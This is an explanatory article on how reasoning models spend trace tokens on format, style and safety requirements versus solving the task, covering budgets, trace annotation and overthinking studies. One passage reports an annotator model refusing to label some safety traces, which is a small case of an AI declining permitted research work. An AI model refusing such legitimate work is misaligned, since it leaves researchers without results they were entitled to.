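# How reasoning models divide test-time compute between presentation and substance

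## What a reasoning budget is and how requirements can use it up

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate working before it gives a final answer. Current examples are GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and the Gemini 4 models from Google. People use these models for mathematics, programming, science and long office tasks, and they usually also want the solution presented in a certain way, such as in a table, in under 200 words, in a friendly tone, or in JSON, a strict notation that other programs can read. Developers add their own rules, for instance about safety. A requirement is any such demand beyond solving the task. Meeting it may use up working that the task needed, and researchers have tried to find out how often this happens and how much it lowers accuracy.

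### Tokens, traces and test-time compute

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The model produces one token at a time, and each new token takes another pass through the network, with everything written so far as input. A longer response therefore takes more computation. It also lets the model write down more intermediate results, which it can use when producing every later token.

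A reasoning trace is a model's intermediate working, which developers also call "thinking", "thoughts" or "chain of thought". Test-time compute is the computation used to answer one query, as opposed to training the model, and people usually count it in generated tokens. The sample question in *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The trace, shown in summary, is three terse lines of division and the result, 21. The answer then opens with a heading and puts the name of the method in bold.

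Traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem, according to OpenAI's current guide to reasoning models. A sample response in Google's *Gemini thinking*, to a puzzle about who lives in which of three houses, has 297 tokens of trace and 171 of answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the small gpt-oss-20b model averaged more than 20,000 trace tokens per problem on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students.

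Users pay for the full reasoning trace but often see none of it. OpenAI hides the raw trace, bills it at the output rate, and reports its token count. Anthropic never returns the raw trace. It offers a summary written by a different model, and on its newer models the summary is hidden unless the developer turns it on. Anthropic bills for the full trace either way, so the billed token count does not match the visible one. Google also charges for the full trace and shows at most a summary.

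Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have reasoning traces that outsiders can read. OpenAI's gpt-oss writes its trace and its final answer in separate, readable channels. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, returns the trace in its own field. Readable traces matter for research because, when the trace is hidden, an outsider can sometimes learn that a requirement added 1,500 tokens, but not whether the model used them to plan a table or to check a sum.

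### What sets the budget

The reasoning budget is the number of tokens available for the trace. A hard cap, an effort setting and habits learned in training all help determine it, and they behave differently when a requirement is added.

The hard cap limits the length of the whole response. OpenAI's cap covers the trace, the visible answer and some invisible formatting tokens. Anthropic's and Google's caps also cover both trace and answer. When the response reaches the cap, generation stops, which is called truncation. Because the trace comes first, truncation cuts the answer before it cuts the trace. OpenAI warns that a response can reach the cap before any visible token appears, in which case the customer pays for the input and the trace but gets no answer. It suggests reserving at least 25,000 tokens when starting out. For long programming tasks with Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic's *Effort*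 recommends 128,000, the most that model allows.

According to Google, a tight cap does not make Gemini write more briefly, because Google's infrastructure enforces the cutoff without changing how much the model thinks. Google advises developers who want a cheaper response to lower the thinking level instead. For a very long answer, it advises limiting the thinking through the prompt to leave more room for the answer, since the two share the output limit.

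Effort settings influence how much a model thinks without setting a specific number of tokens. OpenAI's range from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though GPT-6.2 Astra rejects "none". Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels, and its trace cannot be switched off either. The Gemini 4 models offer low, medium and high, with an extra-high level on Gemini 4 Hydrogen, according to *Berpikir*, an Indonesian-language page of Google Cloud's documentation. Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* similarly warns that the levels are relative guidelines. The same level can also produce different amounts of thinking on different models, as "high" does on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.

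In principle, the effort setting affects every token in a Claude response, including the answer, but Anthropic reports that it barely changes the length of Fable 5.2's replies. Someone who lowers it to save money is therefore mostly cutting the reasoning.

Developers used to offer a separate allowance for the trace alone. According to Anthropic's *extended thinking*, this allowance normally had to be smaller than the overall cap, and Claude did not always use all of it. Current Claude models reject the setting. Google still offers one for the Gemini 2.5 series, up to 32,768 tokens on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and notes that the model may use more or fewer tokens than the allowance.

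The effort setting relies on habits that the model learned in training. The gpt-oss models show this most clearly because OpenAI explains how it made them. It trained them to respond to a short phrase in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), such as "Reasoning: low", with shorter or longer traces. On AIME 2025, without tools, the bigger model solved 50.4% of the problems at low effort, 80.0% at medium and 92.5% at high. OpenAI describes the returns on most tasks as log-linear, which means that each doubling of length adds roughly the same amount of accuracy. On a set of difficult health conversations, however, the smaller model scored 9.0 at low effort, 12.9 at medium and 10.8 at high. The drop at high effort may be a case of overthinking.

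The ordinary wording of a prompt can also change these habits. Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, whose examples use the older Claude Opus 4.8, gives one sentence to add to a message for more thinking ("Please think hard before responding") and another for less ("Answer directly without deliberating"). It adds that the result can depend on the exact phrasing. Requirements are part of that wording, so one meant only for the answer, such as "Reply in one short sentence", may well shorten the trace too, and nobody would notice if the trace is hidden.

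### Presentation and substance

Substance is the reasoning and resulting content that determine whether the answer is right. Presentation is the form the answer takes, such as its layout, tone, length, language or choice of words. In the common divisor example, 21 is substance and the heading is presentation.

In most cases, a requirement concerns presentation if the same answer would still count as correct without it, and substance otherwise. For example, the bullet points in a recipe are presentation if the recipe is good without them.

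The test is harder to apply in some important cases because the format is part of the task. When a nurse asks for a dose in milligrams, the unit is part of the answer, since "5" with no unit, or with the wrong one, could kill someone. A proof written for a proof-checking program must follow that program's language exactly, and a proof the program cannot parse fails, however good its idea. In these cases, the tokens used for format are no more wasted than those used for the algebra.

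Safety rules are hard to classify for a different reason. A rule that requires a warning at the end of an answer seems to concern presentation, but a safety rule can also determine whether the model answers at all. If the model refuses, a benchmark marks the question as wrong, even though the model may have been able to solve it. It is better to count these refusals separately from lost reasoning, because they can result from policy rather than inability.

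For everything else, the natural baseline is a freeform answer, which has no format requirement. Compliance overhead is then the increase in tokens and the drop in accuracy that the requirement causes. A requirement can have either effect without the other, for example by adding a thousand tokens and leaving accuracy unchanged.

### Four routes from a requirement to a worse answer

1. **The requirement takes tokens from a limited budget.** The model may plan a layout in the trace, count words, or check a draft against a rule, and the answer itself may grow longer. Anthropic recommends high effort on Claude Haiku 5.5 for "strict instruction following", which suggests that compliance takes some reasoning.

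2. **The requirement shortens or reorders the working.** A form with the verdict at the top and the explanation below it makes a model without a trace commit itself before it has worked anything out. An extreme case occurs when a developer forces the model to call a tool, meaning an outside program such as a search engine. On Claude models that accept this demand, Anthropic explains, the response starts with the tool call and has no trace at all.

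3. **The requirement disturbs the reasoning without changing its length.** The model writes as much as before and gets less out of it. Anthropic's documentation has a suggestive case. With thinking switched off, Anthropic warns, Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the developer also wants JSON. There is no trace to shorten here, so a shorter trace cannot be the explanation.

4. **Training for the requirement changes the model.** Developers who train a model to follow formats or refuse dangerous requests alter its parameters, and those same parameters do its mathematics. The damage can then appear on prompts that contain no requirement.

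Researchers call the accuracy lost to a format requirement the format tax, and the reasoning accuracy lost to safety training the safety tax. Both terms refer to the size of a loss without specifying its cause. Different possible causes lead to different predictions, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to rerun the test with a higher cap.

| Route | Trace length | Truncation | Accuracy under a higher cap |
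|---|---|---|---|
| Takes tokens from the budget | Longer, or the answer is longer | More frequent under a tight cap | The loss shrinks and then disappears |
| Shortens or reorders the working | Shorter, or the same with steps in another order | No more frequent | The loss remains |
| Disturbs the reasoning | Unchanged | Unchanged | The loss remains |
| Changes the model through training | Longer or shorter, even with no requirement in the prompt | More frequent only if responses grow longer | Only the part due to truncation disappears |

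Suppose a task needs 7,000 tokens for the working and a plain answer, and a requirement adds another 1,500. Under a cap of 8,000, the freeform response finishes with 1,000 tokens to spare. With the requirement, the response needs 8,500 tokens, so the cap cuts it off 500 tokens before the end, where the answer is. Under a cap of 16,000, the same response finishes with 7,500 tokens to spare. The requirement still makes it about 21% longer, but the answer now fits. If accuracy were still lower with the requirement under the larger cap, lack of room could not be the reason.

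The requirement affects only some of the questions in a test set. With the same 1,500 extra tokens and a cap of 8,000, it causes failures only on questions that need more than 6,500 tokens and at most 8,000. Shorter questions still fit under the cap, and longer ones fail even without the requirement. In general, if a question needs *N* tokens, the requirement adds *r*, and the cap is *C*, the additional truncated share is the share of questions with *C* − *r* < *N* ≤ *C*. Two studies of the same model and requirement can therefore report very different effects just because they chose different caps.

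The table's weakness is that it treats the budget as a hard cap. Suppose instead that the model in the example has learned to stop after about 7,000 tokens whatever the prompt. The requirement uses 1,500 of them, leaving 5,500 for the task. The response is no longer than before, it isn't cut off, and a higher cap doesn't help, so the result looks the same as disturbed reasoning. Only a readable trace or a test at a higher effort level could reveal the shortage. The loss might be modest. If the log-linear pattern held here and each doubling of the working added 10 points of accuracy, a cut from 7,000 tokens to 5,500 would lower accuracy by about 3.5 points.

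### Comparing the same questions twice

Those points are percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, it falls by 5 percentage points, or by 6.25 percent of its original value. The two measures are easy to confuse, and the second makes the same drop sound worse.

Whether a 5-point fall means anything depends on how many answers changed in each direction. The best design is a paired comparison, in which the model answers the same questions under both conditions and the researcher counts the answers that flip. Suppose, in another invented case, that a model gets 160 of 200 questions right in freeform and 150 right when it must use JSON. Ten answers might have gone from right to wrong and none the other way, or 40 might have gone from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. The net loss is 10 questions in both cases, but the first is much stronger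 evidence that requiring JSON lowers accuracy.

If JSON had no effect, each flip would be equally likely to go in either direction. Ten flips would then all go the same way only about once in 500 attempts, so the first pattern is strong evidence of harm. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. It excludes questions that the model gets right both times or wrong both times, which is why pairing is so useful. If each condition used a different set of questions, chance differences between the sets could easily produce a gap of 5 points.

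Some flips happen without any requirement, because models do not give the same response every time. Google Cloud tells developers that a Gemini model may answer some requests without any trace even when thinking is turned on. A careful researcher therefore runs the freeform condition twice and counts the flips between the two runs. If 60 answers change between those runs, then 70 flips under JSON are weak evidence that the JSON requirement had an effect.

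## What reasoning traces show about where the tokens go

If a requirement takes tokens from a limited budget, a readable trace should show it. The trace may be longer than the freeform one, or it may stay the same length while sentences about the requirement replace sentences about the problem. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) looked for both effects and found little of either.

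The researchers gave six open-weight models competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For the trace analysis, the models reasoned in a separate block before answering, and no response could exceed 8,192 tokens.

### Format words and trace length

Lee and colleagues counted the sentences in each trace that contained a format-related keyword, such as "JSON", "XML", "format" or "structure". Some of these words also appear in ordinary reasoning, for instance when a chemistry question is about the structure of a molecule. So they ran the same count on the freeform traces, where the model has no format to discuss, and subtracted the result.

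Without a format requirement, between 0.6% and 0.8% of each model's sentences were about format. With one, three models stayed at that level, and the other three rose to 2.0%, 3.0% and 3.0%. The largest increase was 2.4 percentage points, or about 170 tokens in a trace of 7,000 if sentences about format are as long as other sentences. Under a hard cap, 170 extra tokens would cut off only the responses that would otherwise have finished within 170 tokens of the cap.

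The freeform control corrects for false alarms but not for misses. A model can plan its layout without using any of the obvious keywords, for example by writing "only the number goes in the second field", and it can draft the whole JSON object in its trace without writing the word "JSON". The true share of format planning could therefore be higher than 3%.

Planning that the keywords miss still takes tokens, so comparing trace lengths should catch some of it. For each question, Lee and colleagues compared the number of thinking tokens in the freeform condition and under a format requirement. Across more than 28,000 pairs, the correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that one length predicts the other perfectly. They conclude that the difficulty of the question drives the length of the trace, not the format.

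That is probably right, but a correlation is an odd choice of evidence here, because it would be a perfect 1 even if a format requirement added exactly 500 tokens to every trace. The average difference within pairs would be more useful, and it can't be calculated from a correlation. A correlation of 0.72 also means that freeform length accounts for only about half of the variation in length under a format (0.72² ≈ 0.52). Some of the remaining variation must be chance, but we can't tell how much without a second freeform run.

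The bigger problem is that Lee and colleagues dropped every pair in which either response reached the 8,192-token ceiling. They had a good reason, because nobody knows how long a truncated trace would have become, but these are the pairs in which crowding out would show. Suppose a question takes 7,900 tokens in freeform and would take 8,400 with JSON. The JSON response hits the ceiling and may lose its answer, and then the pair is dropped from the comparison.

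The appendix that reports the correlation doesn't say how many pairs were dropped, but the ceiling seems to have mattered for some models. OLMo 3 7B's freeform accuracy on the logic puzzles fell from 69.3% to 51.7% with thinking turned on, as expected if many of its traces hit the ceiling. Qwen3-32B, by contrast, solved 93.7% of the mathematics problems with thinking on, so truncation cannot have been common there.

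The analysis is therefore good evidence that format requirements add little explicit planning when the budget is ample, but it provides almost no evidence about tight budgets.

Format requirements had a clearer effect on the length of the visible output. About 71% of the formatted outputs were shorter than their freeform counterparts, and the median difference was 162 tokens. For a model that reasons in its visible answer, it seems more likely that the format requirement shortens the reasoning than that it uses up the tokens available for it.

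### How researchers cut and label a trace

Keyword searches can find text on one topic, but they leave the other 97% of the trace unexplained. To explain the rest, researchers divide traces into segments and label each by its function, such as restating the problem, deriving a result, checking it or stating a conclusion.

Researchers who analyze reasoning traces first have to decide where each segment ends. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, labelled whole sentences. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng (2026), in *Routes of Reasoning*, used sentences or clauses, with a median length of 16 tokens. For programming traces, *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026) describes a coarser method that splits the text at blank lines, then divides segments of more than about 220 tokens at words such as "Now", "Wait" and "Then". Pardinas, Kamalloo and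 colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, had GPT-5.4 split the traces and required that the joined pieces match the original character for character.

The next step is to write a codebook, a list of labels with rules for telling similar ones apart. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* developed its codebook over four rounds of 12 traces each and tested whether annotators agreed on 8 more before labelling the main sample of 104 traces and 3,943 segments by hand. Most other papers use a language model to label traces with the codebook.

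The annotator usually needs to see the whole trace, because the same equation can be a new result, a remembered fact or a repetition. One trace in *Routes of Reasoning* answers a simple question about how fast a man travels against a 2 km/h current if he travels at 12 km/h with it. Under the codebook, repeating the two given speeds is restatement, working out 12 − 2 = 10 is execution, and announcing the answer of 8 km/h is conclusion. The model then writes, "Wait, let me check if I did that right." This fits both reflection, because it expresses doubt, and planning, because it proposes a next step. Wang and colleagues report that the boundary between these two categories is the one most often ambiguous. The model goes on to derive the same 8 km/h three more times.

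### What the labelled traces contain

The most detailed breakdown of token use comes from Li and colleagues, who took their sentence labels from Alan Schoenfeld's studies of people thinking aloud while solving mathematics problems. They used GPT-5 to label 410,991 sentences that 15 models wrote in response to 100 competition problems. The figures below are shares of all tokens, including those in the final answer.

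| Label | What the sentence does | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-32B, thinking on | Qwen3-32B, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Takes in the problem | 3.5% | 2.9% | 6.9% |
| Analyze | Works out the problem's structure | 30.8% | 25.6% | 13.0% |
| Plan | Commits to a next step | 5.7% | 7.8% | 6.8% |
| Implement | Carries out a calculation or step | 36.4% | 36.9% | 65.8% |
| Explore | Tries out an uncertain idea | 9.2% | 11.6% | 1.0% |
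| Verify | Checks a result | 10.2% | 10.5% | 3.4% |
| Monitor | Comments on progress or confusion | 1.5% | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Answer | States the final answer | 2.9% | 3.0% | 2.8% |
| Average tokens per response | | 9,250 | 12,931 | 2,649 |

With thinking on, Qwen3-32B used almost five times as many tokens overall and about fifteen times as many for checking, which rose from 91 tokens per response to 1,363. On problems as hard as these, its average response would not have fitted within the 8,192-token ceiling in *The Format Tax*, which includes Qwen3-32B among its six models.

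These shares are hard to compare with those from other studies. Pardinas and colleagues counted steps, regardless of length, in the traces of a 15-billion-parameter model on the AIME mathematics competition. They found that 5.3% of the steps were verification and another 21.4% were "non-productive", meaning that they repeated something the model had already established. After further training, the figures were 8.1% and 14.2%. They told the annotator to label repeated checks non-productive, whereas in Li's scheme these would presumably still count as Verify. So the gap between 5% and 10% may be largely due to the different definitions.

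Yin, Shi and colleagues found in *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) that shares in programming also vary with the quality of the trace. They combined three of their labels (testing, writing code and auxiliary remarks) into a "closure share". For DeepSeek-R1, this share was 41% in traces that a panel of judges considered coherent and 24% in the others. The incoherent traces were also longer, averaging 6,609 tokens against 3,690.

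None of these schemes has a category for checking presentation requirements. Yin's "problem understanding" category covers requirements, but only those of the program to be written. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) comes closest in wording, with "checking constraints" as one kind of re-check, but its example is a condition of the mathematics problem itself, that a point must lie inside a square. A sentence such as "I need to keep this under 200 words" would be counted under planning, restatement or some leftover label, and readers could not separate it out from the published totals.

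The published analysis of *Apriel-Reasoner*'s traces covers only mathematics, which is a little surprising. One of the model's five training domains rewarded it for the fraction of output constraints it satisfied, so there were probably also traces full of requirement-checking.

The labelled traces do show how much slack there can be. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3.6 reached its first answer at a median of 8% of the way through the trace, compared with 11% for Qwen3 and 21% for Gemma 4. Much of the rest was checking. A requirement that displaced some of that checking might not reduce accuracy at all, but one that displaced the reasoning that produced the first answer might reduce it a lot. Counting requirement sentences would not distinguish these cases.

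### Whether annotators agree

Two annotators will sometimes choose the same label by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

GPT-5 matched the human labels on 86.3% of the 7,067 sentences that Li and colleagues used as a test. Chance alone would have produced about 20% agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.83, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Yin and colleagues report a kappa of 0.82 for programming traces.

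Other results are less reassuring. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), which also uses eight labels, GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human annotators on 64 of 84 segments, or 76%. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026), a study of logical reasoning, agreement on the main label of a reasoning model's trace started at a kappa of 0.29 and rose only to 0.48 after the annotators relabelled the traces under a revised scheme. Wang and colleagues do not report human agreement.

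*ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that its annotators most often disagreed about whether a piece of a trace was reasoning or something else. Separating substance from presentation requires getting that distinction right.

*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini gave more than 90% of tokens the same label when it labelled 1,000 sets of traces a second time. The labels are therefore stable, but they may not be accurate, because a model that misapplies a category can do so the same way each time.

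Even a good annotator can badly misestimate the share of a rare category. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 sentences in a trace are about layout. The annotator finds 18 of them but also mislabels 2% of the other 980, or about 20 sentences, as layout. The reported share is then 3.8%, nearly double the true 2%. Lee's freeform control is valuable because the false alarms appear in both conditions, so most of them cancel out in the comparison. A study with labelled segments could use the same kind of control.

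The keyword method has its own errors, and *Routes of Reasoning* gives an idea of their size. Searching its labelled traces for words expressing doubt, such as "wait" and "hmm", would have missed 29% of the reflection segments and wrongly picked up 13% of the execution segments. Words for doubt are vaguer than "JSON", so the keyword count in *The Format Tax* may well be more accurate, at least for formats that have a name.

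### Safety rules and style

*Annotating the Chain-of-Thought* (Chacón Menke, Phan and Kamioka, 2025) comes closest to measuring the share of reasoning spent on safety. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label 52,473 sentences with 20 behaviours. The sentences came from traces by Qwen3-8B and three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, two with 8 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. Two groups of labels concern safety directly. One covers flagging a prompt as harmful and raising safety, legal or ethical concerns. The other covers planning to refuse, looking for a harmless reading of the request, and suggesting a safer alternative. Together they make up 40% of all labels, ranging from 29% for the largest model to 55% for one of the small ones.

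Every prompt behind the 40% figure came from a collection of harmful requests, for which deciding whether to help is most of the task, so the figure doesn't show how much reasoning a safety rule usually adds. It is also a share of labels rather than tokens, and one sentence could carry up to three labels. These data don't measure how much a model thinks about safety while solving an ordinary algebra problem.

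Safety traces are harder to label automatically because the annotator model may refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 declined to label 9.4% of 500 traces, almost all of them on harmful prompts, so the missing labels are concentrated where the safety reasoning is. The same study found that most wavering between refusing and helping did not change the final response.

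No one seems to have published a count of how often OpenAI's gpt-oss models consult their safety rules in their reasoning traces, or of how many tokens any open model spends planning its tone and style. Anyone can run gpt-oss and look for examples, but a few striking traces can show that the behaviour occurs but not how common it is.

### What a count leaves out

Planning takes up only 4% to 8% of the tokens in the traces that Li and colleagues labelled from seven open reasoning models, but a single plan can start a long stretch of work. Wang and colleagues tested this on a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through a few of many small sub-networks called experts. Switching off 200 experts associated with planning shortened responses to 100 mathematics problems by 22%, while doing the same to experts associated with reflection lengthened them by 5%. Their explanation is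 that each new round of checking begins with a plan, such as "Let me check again."

A sentence about a requirement could work in the same way. "Every bullet must have fewer than ten words" might start a recount of the whole draft, and the recount could contain only words and numbers. The sentence might also lead to nothing, or even replace one that the model would have written anyway. When Wang and colleagues sorted plans by keyword, for instance, they took "box", "final" and "format" as signs that the model was wrapping up.

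A requirement can also affect a model's reasoning without appearing in the trace. Chacón Menke and colleagues built a detector for each labelled behaviour from the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. On harmless prompts, the detector for "flag prompt as harmful" still responded during the first few tokens. They suggest that the model may be screening each request before it starts. If so, counting sentences in the trace would miss this screening. A format instruction might similarly change which method a model chooses, or how much detail it writes down, without the trace mentioning format.

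Li and colleagues could label only the visible answers from OpenAI's o3-mini because its reasoning trace is hidden. Those answers averaged 1,027 tokens and looked much like those of models that do no separate reasoning. Researchers can still run the same questions with and without a requirement to see whether the token total changes, but the total would stay the same if the model used 300 fewer tokens on checking and 300 more on layout.

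## What happens when reasoning is cut short or extended

When a requirement displaces part of a reasoning trace, whether it does harm depends on what the displaced tokens contributed. Researchers can't determine this by labeling parts of the trace, because a check that looks redundant may be the one that catches a mistake. They therefore interrupt the trace and see what the model answers.

### Stopping a trace at successive points

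To cut reasoning short, a researcher keeps only the first part of a complete trace, adds the marker that ends the thinking, and has the model answer. Repeating this at many points along the same trace, and collecting several answers at each, gives a curve of accuracy against the length of reasoning kept.

In October 2026, Guan, Li and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, described in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*. They tested six open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 963 questions in mathematics, science and programming. Each model wrote 16 reasoning traces per question. The researchers sampled 16 answers at each of a series of stopping points, which were about 256 tokens apart and ran from before any thinking to the end of the full trace.

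They then defined two measures of overthinking. Let L(*k*) be the number of thinking tokens kept at point *k*, P(*k*) the share of the 16 answers that are correct there, and *n* the end of the trace. Let *k*\* be the earliest point at which P reaches its highest value. Then:

Overthinking ratio = 1 − L(*k*\*) / L(*n*)

Accuracy degradation = P(*k*\*) − P(*n*)

Suppose a trace has 8,000 tokens. Accuracy peaks after 2,000 tokens, when 14 of the 16 answers are right, and at the end 12 are right. The overthinking ratio is 6,000/8,000 = 75%, and the accuracy degradation is 87.5% − 75% = 12.5 percentage points.

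The models used 8,281 thinking tokens on average, and 64.3% of them came after measured accuracy peaked. By the end of the trace, accuracy had fallen 9.03 points. The drop ranged from 5.64 points for Qwen3-30B to 13.40 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output.

| Test | Average thinking tokens | Accuracy with no thinking | Accuracy with full thinking | Overthinking ratio | Accuracy degradation (points) |
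|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 13,121 | 13.1% | 67.2% | 57.2% | 4.88 |
| MATH-500 (easier competition mathematics) | 3,678 | 69.1% | 94.6% | 78.8% | 1.83 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 5,668 | 37.0% | 63.2% | 61.4% | 16.98 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 10,659 | 25.8% | 62.1% | 59.9% | 12.42 |
| Average | 8,281 | 36.3% | 71.8% | 64.3% | 9.03 |

Thinking roughly doubles average accuracy overall, and the extra tokens are more often useless than harmful. Late in a trace, most steps don't change measured accuracy, but among those that do, drops become more common relative to gains. MATH-500 has the largest share of tokens after the accuracy peak but the smallest loss in accuracy, presumably because the models can answer so many of its questions almost immediately and then keep the answer.

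### How much of the loss is real

Accuracy degradation can never be negative, because the researchers pick the maximum accuracy from a set of points that includes the end of the trace. Random variation therefore always pushes the measured degradation up.

The effect can be large. If a model's true accuracy is 50% at each of 33 stopping points in a trace, and 16 answers are sampled at each point, the highest-scoring point would have about 12 correct answers on average, or 75%. The measured degradation would be around 25 points, even though true accuracy never changed. The highest-scoring point could fall anywhere in the trace, so at least half of the trace would typically count as overthinking.

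Guan and colleagues' robustness check shows this bias. With only 4 of the 16 answers per point, the average degradation rose to 11.07 points and the overthinking ratio to 74.7%. The figures were 9.87 points and 69.1% with 8 answers, and 9.34 points and 66.2% with 12. Both measures were still falling at 16, so the true values are probably lower than the headline figures. The bias is largest where the model is unsure of its answer, which may help explain why the multiple-choice science questions show the biggest loss.

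*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (Zhou, Rong and Lin, November 2026) avoids this problem by choosing its stopping points without looking at how the traces end. The researchers ran a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500 and found the first checkpoint in each trace at which a forced answer was correct. They then had the model continue four separate times from each of these 379 checkpoints. Continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the right answer at 348 of the checkpoints, and a small number of problems accounted for most of the losses.

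For mathematics, the two studies agree more closely than their headline results do. Both tested the same 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on MATH-500. Guan and colleagues measured a degradation of 2.82 points. Zhou and colleagues found that perfect stopping would gain 2.5 points, though they used only the harder problems and a tighter cap. The 9-point average comes mainly from science and programming, which Zhou and colleagues didn't test.

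Many published curves show accuracy falling steeply with length because they usually average over the traces still running at each length, and the traces that finish early tend to be the easy, correct ones. Suppose four traces are running and three have the right answer. If two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the remaining two is 50%, down from 75%, even though no answer has changed. For the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy among running traces fell by 4.4 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The traces that kept going improved by 20.0 points, but the loss of those that finished lowered the average by 24.4 points.

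### Right answers that turn wrong

*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, June 2026) reports much higher rates of harm. The study defines a model's minimum reasoning budget for a question as the shortest opening part of the trace from which the model gives the correct answer. It measures this budget in steps, separated at line breaks, and the budget is zero if the model can answer correctly with no written reasoning. It calls the reasoning past this point verbose overthinking if the model still ends with the right answer, and harmful overthinking if it ends with a wrong one.

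For Qwen3, the harmful rate was 22.1% of all questions on GPQA and 33.3% on AIME 2025. For InternS1, a model built for science, the rates were 20.3% and 33.3%. Stopping every trace at its first correct answer would have raised Qwen3's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 58.3% to 91.7% and shortened the average trace from 372.5 steps to 29.9. On six benchmarks that combine images and text, the rates for five other models were mostly between 4% and 16%.

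The large difference from the other two studies is partly due to how Caldarella and colleagues defined a solved question. They sampled one answer at each stopping point and counted the question as solved if any of those answers was correct. A model that guesses among four options at 125 points on a science question will almost certainly pick the right one at least once. They reply that lucky guesses should be most common in multiple-choice tests, but they found harmful overthinking in 24% of the solved free-form questions and only 11% of the solved multiple-choice ones. That is a fair reply, and luck can't easily explain the AIME result, since AIME answers are whole numbers up to 999. But the number of checkpoints still matters. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the distance between checkpoints from 512 tokens to 256, the number of traces that were right early and wrong at the end rose from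 5 to 7 out of 240.

The pattern also appears in large models. *From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (2026) tests whether a model can find the concept that connects several clue words. It reports that Qwen3-max and Kimi-k2 were especially likely to reach the right word and then replace it with a related one.

Another weakness of forced answers is that the model may not have settled on one yet. Zhou and colleagues inserted a false correction into 90 traces at points where the model had the right answer. Only 32.2% of the answers forced immediately afterwards were right, but when they let the model continue, 93.6% of the traces ended correctly, almost the same as without the false correction. The model recovered in the later tokens, which might have been counted as repeated checking.

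The result also depends on how one gets an answer from the unfinished trace. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) compares several methods on traces cut at 500 to 16,000 tokens. An answerer called Jev did better than forcing an answer in 21 of 35 comparisons and worse in none, so an unfinished trace can contain information that a forced answer doesn't reflect.

### Why the spare tokens are hard to use

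Guan and colleagues had to finish the trace, sample hundreds of answers and compare them with the answer key to find the best stopping point. A model in use has none of this information. It also can't rely on a fixed length, because the share of the trace after the peak differed by an average of 20 percentage points between two traces by the same model on the same question.

They calculated what an ideal chooser could do if it knew the accuracy at every point in advance. Full thinking scored 72.3% in this analysis. A chooser that could stop each trace separately could match that score with 14.2% of the tokens and reach about 81% at best. One that had to set a single cap per question would need 35.0% of the tokens to match full thinking and could reach 76%. One that could only turn thinking on or off for each question would need 71.4% of the tokens and could reach 73%. The 81% figure partly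 reflects the same luck as the degradation measure. They also tested one practical method of each kind, and all three fell short of the corresponding ideal.

One way to cut reasoning short is to ask the model for its current answer at regular intervals and stop when the answer no longer changes. Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026), in *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, tested 3,520 versions of this rule on competition mathematics. None met their target of saving at least 10% of the tokens while losing at most 1 point of accuracy. The best version within the accuracy limit saved 0.2% of the tokens.

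In one example, the model was forced to answer partway through a problem and gave the wrong answer, 37, ten times in a row. A rule that requires three matching answers would have stopped there, but the uninterrupted trace reached the correct answer, 46. A stricter rule, which required 12 matching answers, saved 32% of the tokens but stopped 216 times on an answer that the model later abandoned when allowed to continue. In 155 of those cases, the model would have gone on to correct a mistake. In only 16 would it have lost a right answer, and in the other 45 it would have swapped one wrong answer for another.

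Caldarella and colleagues got a similar result with a simpler version. Stopping after five unchanged answers shortened the traces from 17.2 steps to 8.9 but lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

Stopping on the model's confidence works better. A method called DEER waits for a natural break in the reasoning, has the model try an answer, and stops if the model assigns it a high enough probability. In Mo and colleagues' tests, it saved 28.2% of the tokens and lost 0.33 points. This suggests that much of the unneeded reasoning on mathematics problems can be cut, but only with a stopping rule built for the purpose. A request for a table or a friendly tone contains no such rule, so if it displaces some of the reasoning, it may displace useful steps.

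### When a cap removes the answer

In all of these experiments, the researcher makes the model answer when its reasoning is cut short. An ordinary hard cap stops the model without requiring an answer, so a model that is still checking its work may never state the result. Accuracy under a cap therefore depends on both how often the model finishes and how often it is right.

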